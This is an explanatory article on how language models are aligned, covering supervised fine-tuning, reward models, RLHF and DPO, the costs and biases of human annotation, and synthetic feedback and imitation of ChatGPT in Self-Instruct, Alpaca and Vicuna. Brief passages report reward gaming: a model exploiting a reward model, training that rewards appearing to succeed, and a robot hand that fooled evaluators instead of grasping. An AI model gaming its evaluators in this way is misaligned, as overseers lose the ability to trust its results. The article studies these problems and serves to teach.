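# Aligning language models with synthetic feedback instead of human annotation or the outputs of proprietary models

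## How language models are aligned and where the training signal comes from

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it only to predict tokens, using a very large amount of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which some papers call a "vanilla model". It holds a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use, because it hasn't been trained to respond to questions with answers. Alignment training teaches it to do this, along with other behavior people want in an assistant, such as declining to help with a crime.

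The standard recipe for alignment, which OpenAI published in 2022, relies on people to write example answers and compare answers that the model has produced. Many developers who couldn't afford this trained their models on text from ChatGPT or another proprietary model, which outsiders can use only through its owner's service and on its owner's terms. Researchers have since tried to use less human annotation and less text from proprietary models.

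### What a base model does with a request

Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, might well respond to the request "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year-old" with more phrases of the same kind. This is a sensible continuation because such a line often appears on the web in a list of similar lines, and the model has learned to continue the list. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the same pattern, in which a base model might follow "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

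*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares how GPT-3 and InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after alignment training, responded to a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT started telling the story. The team chose the prompt to illustrate this difference but did not pick among the outputs.

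GPT-3 could write stories before it was trained to follow instructions. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes that training as a way to "unlock" abilities the model already had, citing the fact that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Lambert holds a similar view of light training recipes but thinks it fits the largest recent models less well, since their developers now spend far more compute after pretraining. The question matters for attempts to replace human annotators. A cheap, noisy signal might be enough if training only has to pick out the right behaviour from what the model can already do, but it looks much less promising if training has to teach something new.

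### Helpful, honest, harmless

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) proposed that an aligned model should be helpful, honest and harmless, and many later papers adopted these criteria. As Ouyang and colleagues describe them, a helpful model helps users solve their task, an honest model does not fabricate information or mislead, and a harmless model does not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment.

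The 2021 paper acknowledges that "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" are loosely defined, and that they conflict when a user asks for help with something dangerous. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Honesty is also hard to judge because nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so Ouyang and colleagues instead measured truthfulness, or whether the model's statements about the world are correct.

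So no formula for the target exists. It reaches the model only through the examples and comparisons that somebody, or something, supplies.

### The three stages

Suppose two answers to the moon-landing request are on the table:

- Answer A: "People built a very big rocket, flew it to the Moon, walked around, picked up some rocks and came home."
- Answer B: "Apollo 11 used lunar orbit rendezvous: the lunar module separated from the command module and descended to the Sea of Tranquillity."

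Both are true. Only A suits a six-year-old.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer trains the model to reproduce demonstrations, which are examples of good answers, such as A. The model learns them token by token, with the same prediction loss as in pretraining, except that in practice, as Lambert notes, developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write answers and not requests. After enough demonstrations, the model responds to a question by answering it. But SFT doesn't use B, so the model gets a text to imitate and no information about which other texts are worse. Someone also has to write every demonstration. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert one.

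The second stage uses such comparisons. A labeller reads A and B and marks A as better, which makes a preference pair: A is the chosen answer and B the rejected one. From many thousands of pairs the developer trains a reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model with its output changed from text to a single number. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score that the reward model gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$, with $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The loss for one pair is

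$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into the probability that a labeller prefers one answer to the other. This is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons in which that probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the reward model gives A 1.2 and B 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, which means a 69% chance that a labeller prefers A. The labeller did prefer A, so the loss is $-\log 0.69$, or 0.37. Had the labeller chosen B, the loss would have been 1.17, and training would have pushed the scores hard in the other direction. When the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69 whichever answer the labeller prefers.

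Adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the formula's result, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. The formula also uses only a pair of answers and their ordering, regardless of who chose between them. A careful labeller, another model and a coin toss would all produce data in the right format, so it is possible to replace people at this stage, but also easy to do so badly.

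In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the SFT model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the SFT model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO). With human comparisons behind the reward model, the whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its objective is

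$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The first term increases with the average score. The second subtracts a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from the frozen copy's. $\beta$ sets how heavily this penalty is weighted.

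The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment and is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on. If answers with simple words won in its training data, the reward model might give its highest score to "Moon! Rocket! Wow!", and without a penalty the language model would learn to repeat that answer. Rafailov and colleagues give this reason and add that the penalty keeps the answers varied.

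In practice, the developer computes the penalty separately for each answer, as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made A twenty times as likely as it was under the reference model, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3, and A's net reward falls from 1.2 to 0.9.

### Direct preference optimization

This pipeline is expensive and temperamental. It needs several models in memory and constant sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues found that one can get rid of the separate reward model. Their starting point was a known result, that the best possible model under the objective above has an exact form:

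$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The best model takes the frozen model's probabilities, gives more weight to answers with higher scores, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. For the moon-landing pair, whose scores differ by 0.8, the odds of A over B grow by a factor of $e^{0.8/\beta}$. This factor is about 2.2 when $\beta = 1$ and nearly 3,000 when $\beta = 0.1$, so the result depends heavily on the choice of $\beta$.

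Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, because it runs over all possible answers. But the equation also works backwards, giving the score in terms of the model's own probabilities, and when one subtracts B's score from A's the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the result into the reward loss gives direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

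Training aims to raise the probability of the chosen answer, relative to the frozen model, by a larger factor than the probability of the rejected answer. At the start, neither probability has changed and the loss is 0.69. To reach the loss of 0.37 in the worked example, with $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of A over B must grow by the same factor of nearly 3,000. Because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, a rise of about 30% per token is enough in a thirty-token answer.

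Each DPO update pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the model could degenerate. DPO keeps the KL penalty, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes as built in through the frozen reference model. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (Ji, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists overfitting, increasingly long answers, and a tendency to make even the preferred answers less likely as problems with DPO. The last problem can occur because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so the preferred answer's probability can fall as long as the rejected one's falls faster.

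### Who or what marks the better answer

DPO changes the machinery and leaves the data alone. Something still has to decide that A beats B.

| Source of the signal | How it would settle the moon-landing pair | Human input that remains |
|---|---|---|
| People | A labeller reads both answers and picks A | The label itself |
| A proprietary model | ChatGPT compares the answers on request, or writes the demonstration | The human data behind ChatGPT, which its owner holds |
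| An aligned open-weight model | The same, on a model the developer can download and run | Whatever human data went into that model |
| The base model itself | The model compares or writes answers after seeing a few examples in its prompt | The examples, and the text it learned from |
| A written principle | A model applies a sentence such as "prefer the answer that suits the listener's age" | The principle |
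| A rule of thumb | The larger of two models wrote A, so A wins and nobody reads either answer | The choice of rule |

Synthetic feedback means preference pairs, scores or labels produced by models or rules rather than people, so it can come from any row of the table except the first. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The two overlap when, for example, ChatGPT acts as an LLM judge (a language model that scores or compares answers on request) and a smaller model trains on its verdicts. The feedback is then synthetic but depends entirely on ChatGPT. Developers can also distil their own models. Lambert describes recent recipes, including those for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, in which developers train specialist versions of their own model and then distil them into one student.

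A project can also replace human work in only some parts of the process. Ji and colleagues divide synthetic data into instructions, responses and feedback, and each can come from a different source. In Self-Instruct, for example, a model generates new instructions from seed data, a small starting set of tasks that people wrote by hand.

Developers can also train a model without labellers by using a program to check its answers. For a sum or a piece of code, the program can compare the result with a known answer or run tests, and the model is rewarded when it passes. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it has become a large part of how developers train models for mathematics and programming. But such checks can't determine which of two correct explanations of the moon landing is better for a child, or how to weigh a user's wishes against someone else's safety.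 In 2022, OpenAI described the problems it wanted to solve as "complex and subjective" and beyond simple automatic metrics. Training recipes still use preferences alongside verifiable rewards. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers after a stage with about a million preference pairs. DeepSeek R1, the model that made verifiable rewards famous, finished with a round of training that combined them with reward models trained on preferences.

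### No human labels, few human labels, no proprietary teacher

Papers in this field make three claims that are easy to confuse: that a model learned its behaviour with no human labels, that it needed only a few, and that no proprietary model served as its teacher. The third claim concerns who owns the teacher model, so it is compatible with any amount of human work. Dolly-v2, an open model from 2023, had no proprietary teacher because people annotated all 15,000 of its training instructions. Alpaca, from the same year, learned from 52,000 examples that InstructGPT had generated.

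*Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2023) presents a method meant to avoid both human annotation and proprietary models, but the method still uses a small amount of human input. It prompts its models with conversations from a set of 14 that people wrote, and filters its pairs with a reward model trained on 20,000 pairs from Stack Exchange, where people write the answers and vote on them. The abstract fairly claims independence from "extensive" human annotation, but the list of contributions drops that qualifier and says that the method builds its data "without relying on human feedback and proprietary LLMs".

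Models like Alpaca depend indirectly on human labels, which is easy to overlook because their developers did not hire large teams of labellers. Alpaca was trained on outputs from InstructGPT, which had learned from human demonstrations and comparisons that OpenAI held.

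## What human annotation costs and where it fails: InstructGPT and Llama 2

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the annotation company Scale AI to produce InstructGPT's human data. Ouyang and colleagues chose them partly for how closely they agreed with the team's own judgments. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The team looked for about 75% agreement on the flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the replies.

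The contractors' demonstrations gave a training set of 12,725 examples. This took less writing than one might expect, because half of the answers to prompts the contractors had made up themselves were 18 tokens or shorter, and the team sometimes built several examples from one instruction.

For the reward model, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts, most of which came from OpenAI's customers. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the prompts yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, less any ties. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass.

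Labellers had to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeller who followed both sets of instructions could rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

Training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues consider these rates quite high for such a complex task, and note that researchers on an earlier summarization project agreed with each other 73% of the time.

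What does 72.6% mean for a single label? Suppose, unrealistically, that all comparisons are equally hard, that there are no ties, and that each labeller independently sides with the majority view with probability $p$. Two labellers agree when both side with the majority or both go against it:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.726, \qquad p \approx 0.84.$$

About one label in six would then go against the majority. A majority vote of three labellers would cut that to about one in fourteen, at three times the price. OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues give cost as the reason.

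### Llama 2's million comparisons

Meta collected far more for Llama 2, its 2023 family of open-weight models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 comparisons. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the model, chose one, and rated how much better it was on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Meta used separate guidelines and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

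Meta started with millions of demonstrations from outside datasets but got better results by replacing them with a few thousand cleaner ones from its own vendors. It then compared 180 human-written answers with samples from the model trained on such answers, and found that the model's were often just as good. Paying people to write answers that the model could already match was hard to justify, so Meta moved annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them.

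Meta had to keep paying for new comparisons because, as the chat model improved, its answers drifted away from those the reward model had been trained to score, and the reward model's accuracy could fall quickly. Annotators delivered comparisons every week, and Meta collected new ones from the latest model before each round of tuning.

### Money and time

If each comparison annotated for Llama 2 took five minutes, including writing the prompt, the whole set would have taken about 118,000 hours, or 57 people working full time for a year. The average AI trainer earns $31 an hour, according to figures from Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI laboratories, cited in Dagens PS's Swedish article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. At that wage the labour would cost $3.7 million, and if the vendor kept a third of the price, Meta would have paid about $5.5 million. The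 five minutes is a guess and the wage is recent, so the true bill could easily be several times higher or lower.

A company like Meta can afford this. Pretraining the Llama 2 family took 3.3 million GPU hours, so on these assumptions the computing cost more than the annotation if a GPU hour cost more than about $1.70. Ouyang and colleagues likewise say their data and training runs cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3. Cost is a much stronger reason to avoid human annotation for a university group, which can't spend $5 million on labels and then do it again when its model changes.

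More money doesn't remove the trade-off between cost and quality either. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) separate the problems that better practice could fix from those that require something other than RLHF. They put this trade-off in the second group because a finite budget always forces a choice, for example between labelling efficiently and including long conversations. They also note that annotators paid per example have a reason to hurry, and that knowledge workers increasingly pass their tasks to chatbots, so a developer may be paying human rates for synthetic feedback.

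### Annotators disagree

Meta's four-step scale lets us break the disagreement down by rating. The figures below give the share of held-out comparisons on which each reward model picked the same answer as the annotator, with each model tested on its own kind of data.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
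| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

In the bottom row, the models are barely more accurate than chance. Touvron and colleagues attribute the decline to subjective judgments and fine details, and report that annotators also agreed less when the two answers were similar. A large share of a million comparisons can therefore contain little for a model to learn.

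They reply that the top row matters most, because a wrong score there would do the most damage to the chat model. They also found that accuracy was still rising as they added data. Better procedure also helps. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, recommends clear guidelines and asking annotators to give reasons with their rankings. Hiring experts doesn't fully solve the problem, because different groups of experts may also disagree, according to the survey.

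Some disagreements should stay in the data because neither side is wrong. Parents, for example, differ over how much orbital mechanics a six-year-old can follow. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, that group's preferences might deserve more weight than the average. An LLM judge that always gave the same verdict would remove such disagreements from the dataset without resolving them.

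### Confident and long answers

Biases that annotators share are worse than random disagreement because collecting more labels doesn't average them out. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, looked for such biases in two experiments with crowdworkers.

In the first, one group rated the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by models, and another group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, much more than factual errors or distortions of what the user had written. A single preference label can therefore hide the kind of mistake a careful reader would most want to know about.

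In the second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, as if they didn't know the topic. The researchers checked 300 examples for each error type themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers underreported factual errors, especially when the answer sounded confident. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. Annotators might well prefer an answer that firmly but wrongly dates the first moon landing to 1968 over one that says "I think it was 1969".

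Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that people reward confidence itself, since good answers may simply be more confident. Hosking and colleagues also found that an RLHF-trained Llama 2 model was more assertive than a model from Cohere at the same level of rated quality. They are right to call this finding preliminary, because the two models differ in many ways besides RLHF.

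The evidence on length is weaker. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The study attributed this to ChatGPT's verbose, chatty style. But people preferred the human answers in most cases, so the result is better evidence that a smooth style can hide errors than that people prefer longer answers.

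Hosking and colleagues think trained annotators with good incentives, or several annotators per answer, could reduce these biases. The instructions annotators receive also affect the results. OpenAI told its labellers to mark down rambling answers and reward humility, which may have made InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories and concluded that there was no hard evidence for any of them. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the labellers favoured hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference.

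### A narrow pool

Nineteen of OpenAI's labellers answered an anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. Around 96% of the data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues say the labellers do not represent everyone who will use the models or be affected by them.

The InstructGPT paper tested whether its labellers' preferences carried over to other labellers. Reward models trained on four-fifths of the labellers predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labellers whose choices they had trained on. The drop is small, but all the labellers came through the same two vendors, so the test is weak evidence about the preferences of people outside that pool.

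Casper and colleagues report that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, though the cause is unclear. They class annotator selection as a problem that better practice, such as wider recruitment, could address. Replacing the annotators with a model wouldn't by itself widen the pool, because the model's preferences come from web text and from whoever aligned it, and someone still has to write its instructions.

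### Reading harmful text

Teaching a model to refuse or avoid harmful material requires examples of that material, and when humans label the examples, they have to read them. In its safety guidelines, Meta told annotators to focus on adversarial prompts, which are written to provoke bad behaviour. Both answers were unsafe in 35% of the safety comparisons and exactly one was unsafe in another 18%, so annotators read at least one unsafe answer in more than half of the comparisons.

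It is harder to establish how much harm this does. OpenAI's labellers, whose work included some violent and sexual text, mostly told its survey that they enjoyed the task, and nobody disagreed that the pay was fair. But only 19 people responded, and the company surveying them was also paying them. Business Insider's survey of more than 60 data labellers around the world was less positive. According to Мінфін's Ukrainian summary, *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), the work can pay thousands of dollars a month but is often monotonous and chaotic, and sometimes morally draining.

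Better pay, shorter shifts and the right to skip a task would improve the job, but annotators would still have to read unsafe answers. That exposure is among the better reasons for having a model do most of the labelling. People would need to check a sample of the model's labels, but they would read far fewer unsafe answers.

### Tasks that people cannot judge

Better pay and instructions don't help an annotator who can't tell which answer is right. Casper and colleagues treat this as a fundamental limit of RLHF. In one experiment they cite, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. In another, people overlooked security holes in code written with a model's help.

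Training can then reward a model for appearing to succeed. In one case they describe, researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using judgments from people who saw only flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, and the evaluators could not distinguish this from grasping.

Developers can extend the limit, but not remove it, by hiring experts, giving annotators tools, or using automatic checks where these exist. A model may or may not label such tasks better than people. A later section describes an experiment in which labels that a model produced without supervision beat crowdworkers' labels, but a model can also be confidently wrong about things no one can check.

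### The case for keeping people

Asking people is the most direct way to find out how they want a model to behave. A general-purpose judge can miss some of those preferences. Touvron and colleagues at Meta asked GPT-4 to choose the better of two answers, and it matched the annotators' choice 58.6% of the time on helpfulness and 58.1% on safety. Meta's own reward models, trained on the annotators' choices, reached 63.2% and 64.5%. The annotators' choices evidently followed patterns that GPT-4 did not infer from the two answers alone.

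The gap is modest, and the comparison put GPT-4 at a disadvantage because it had only an instruction to pick the best answer, while the annotators had detailed guidelines. A judge with the same guidelines might have done better. Still, people had to write those guidelines and collect human choices to measure how well GPT-4 did.

People can also catch errors that models share. Suppose two models were trained on web text that repeats a false claim about a medicine. If one model includes the claim in an answer and the other, acting as judge, approves it, training reinforces the error. A pharmacist would catch it because her knowledge comes from other sources. A crowdworker who had read the same web pages might not. Casper and colleagues point out that annotators also make correlated mistakes and hold common misconceptions. This is therefore an argument for using people with independent knowledge,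 who cost more.

### What laboratories bought in 2025 and 2026

Mercor's growth suggests that synthetic feedback has not replaced human work at the leading laboratories. The company, which sells such work, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese article that relays The Information's account of a financial document. About 91% of this, or about $560 million, came from developers of foundation models. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or about $2.3 million a day, which is consistent with other reports of daily payments rising from over $1.5 million in February to over $4 million later in the year.

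Besides Mercor, suppliers include Surge AI, which sells training data to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta and has also passed $1 billion in revenue, Dagens PS reports. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* mentions that OpenAI forecast spending $500 million in one year to acquire training data, and less in later years. That figure may include text licences as well as human labour. Even if all of it went to people, it would be under 3% of the more than $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025, a figure Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026) attributes to the Financial Times.

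凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on people who train AI systems, reports that the work has changed because models trained on ratings learned to sound clever but were not reliable enough. Programming was an exception, because a computer can test whether code runs. Laboratories have since paid professionals to create similar tests for other fields by describing in detail what counts as good work. The feature follows Katya, a former journalist who lost her content-marketing work to AI and joined a Mercor project with several hundred other people. For each task, they spent several hours writing a request that a user might make, an ideal answer, and an exhaustive list of the criteria the answer met.

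Such a list can guide an LLM judge through any number of answers. The feedback is then synthetic, but the laboratory still spends heavily on people, who now write the standard instead of judging each answer. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the Chinese data industry, describes the same shift from labels towards tasks, simulated environments to practise them in, and programs that verify the result. A record of someone completing office work from start to finish can sell for around 10,000 yuan. Buyers now test whether a dataset improves a model and have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be very poor. Some suppliers reportedly sell synthetic data with an expert's endorsement.

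Expert annotation pays much more than simple labelling. Dagens PS reports an average of $111 an hour on Mercor, compared with $12 to $25 for simple tasks elsewhere. Mercor's chief executive says that demand for experts is three to four times what the company can supply, but he has a commercial interest in saying so, and most of these pay figures come from Mercor. Some workers get much less than advertised. One company offered Swedish-speaking labellers €26 an hour or more, while workers in the industry described pay as low as €3.

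Experts have not simply replaced crowdworkers, however. Surge still has hundreds of thousands of gig workers. Katya's project stopped without warning after two days, and Mercor later cancelled it. Her next job at Mercor was to rate chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions, much the same work OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT.

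## Models trained on ChatGPT's outputs: Alpaca and Vicuna

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of base models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters, to researchers. According to *LLaMA* (2023), the paper introducing them, the 13-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-3 with less than a tenth as many parameters, and Meta had trained it only on publicly available data. A university group could now retrain a strong base model on rented machines. Willison, in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, describes how quickly people started using the models. One Saturday in March, a programmer had the smallest LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi at ten seconds per token, and by Monday a team at Stanford had released Alpaca.

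LLaMA had no alignment training, and the expensive part of such training was collecting demonstrations. The Stanford team used a three-month-old method to get them from a model that OpenAI had already aligned.

### Self-Instruct

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) wanted to align GPT-3 using text that GPT-3 itself generated. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. The method then expanded this set in four steps.

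1. **New instructions.** The prompt opens with "Come up with a series of tasks", lists eight existing instructions and breaks off after "Task 9:". Six of the eight come from the human-written seeds and two from GPT-3's earlier output. Here a base model's habit of following requests with more requests is exactly what's needed.
2. **Sorting.** GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small fixed set of answers, such as whether an email is a promotion. It sees 31 labelled examples first.
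3. **Worked examples.** For most tasks GPT-3 writes an input and then the output. For classification it picks the label first. Otherwise it tends to produce inputs of only one kind: for a task about spotting grammatical errors, it mostly wrote correct sentences.
4. **Filtering.** A new instruction joins the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing one is below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures overlap by the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Simple rules also remove instructions that mention images, duplicate examples, and examples that give different outputs for the same input.

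None of these filters checks whether an answer is right. The process yielded 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples and cost about $600. One of the researchers reviewed 200 of the examples and found that only 58% had an acceptable output and only 54% had a valid instruction, input and output.

Training on this data still raised GPT-3's score on 119 unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model trained on human demonstrations. The score measures word overlap with a reference answer, and GPT-3 had produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop, so part of the gain must come from learning to answer and then stop. But people who rated answers to 252 new, more practical instructions also put the trained model only 5 percentage points behind the early InstructGPT, though later InstructGPT models did better.

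Those ratings improved little after about 16,000 instructions. Cheap training data with errors in almost half its examples was enough to get GPT-3 to follow instructions, which fits the idea that instruction tuning mostly brings out abilities the base model already has.

Wang and colleagues also had a newer InstructGPT model rewrite all the outputs. GPT-3 trained on the rewritten answers did 10% better. They called this distillation, which Alpaca also used.

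### Alpaca and Vicuna

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) started from the same 175 seed tasks but used text-davinci-003, an InstructGPT model, to write both the new instructions and the answers. Generating 52,000 examples cost less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

Self-Instruct had drawn only on its seed tasks and a base model, whereas Alpaca also inherited the work of OpenAI's contractors.

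Five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, its true win rate could be from about 43% to 58%. The questions may also have been too easy to separate the two models, a problem that Vicuna's developers later raised. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it said that the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam, which was the capital only until 1974. They restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models.

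Vicuna followed on 30 March. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), a post by researchers from Berkeley and other universities, describes training LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's users had already written the requests and chosen which conversations to share, so the team needed no seed tasks and paid OpenAI nothing for the answers. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300.

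LMSYS claims "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in the title of its Vicuna post, and the asterisk leads to a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". GPT-4 gave each answer to 80 questions a score out of ten, and Vicuna's total was 638 against ChatGPT's 693, or 92%. LLaMA-13B, which had no alignment training, got 513 when GPT-4 compared it with Vicuna. This is still 74% of ChatGPT's total, so the percentage makes large differences look small. LMSYS also found that GPT-4 wasn't very good at judging mathematics and code, where a fluent but weak model is easiest to identify.

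### The false promise

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether models like these had caught up with ChatGPT. They trained three base models (GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Their broad dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with about 27,000 answers from a public collection and 10,000 exchanges from Discord channels. They also built a narrow dataset of 6,000 short factual questions and answers, which ChatGPT generated from ten examples in the Natural Questions benchmark.

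About 70 crowdworkers compared answers from ChatGPT and from models trained to imitate it on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They rated roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers as good as or better than ChatGPT's. Using a larger base model improved the ratings, but adding more imitation data soon stopped helping.

The benchmarks gave a much worse picture. Training on the broad dataset left scores for knowledge, coding and problem solving flat or lower than the base model's. On Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31, the results were:

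| Imitation data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow factual questions | 22 | 27 |

Some of the drop in the middle row may come from the answer format. The benchmark is scored by exact match, so a model trained to chat may get no credit for a correct answer if it gives it in a full sentence. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect a conflict between conversational training and the benchmarks. But format can't explain why broad imitation also failed to add knowledge.

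With the narrow dataset, the 13-billion-parameter model closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT (bottom row), so imitation worked on the task the data covered. This result is easy to forget when people cite the paper for the claim that imitation transfers only style.

The imitators did pick up ChatGPT's style quickly. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without imitation training did so 13% of the time, the imitator trained on 150 million tokens 81% of the time, and a second answer from ChatGPT 83% of the time. GPT-4 rated 57% of answers as authoritative in tone before imitation training and 99% after 20 million tokens. In one example, the imitator explained a point about reinforcement learning with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong. Crowdworkers also missed such errors in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4's judgments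 of the imitators followed the same trends as the crowdworkers', so switching to an LLM judge wouldn't have exposed the problem.

The imitators also picked up ChatGPT's safety behavior. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations, they produced less toxic text than the base models and learned to decline in ChatGPT's way. This is encouraging for alignment by imitation, because a developer who already has a capable base model needs it to stay on task, answer clearly and refuse certain requests, and those behaviors transferred most easily. Gudibande and colleagues also say that imitation can replace expensive annotation if the base model is strong enough. But the toxicity test only measures the wording of continuations, so a model could do well on it and still give in to a user who keeps trying to get around a refusal.

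Imitating ChatGPT may also make the student less honest. If ChatGPT's answer contains a fact the student doesn't know, the student learns to produce something that looks like a fact. Gudibande and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be better not to imitate a more knowledgeable model, although they take this argument from other researchers and didn't test it.

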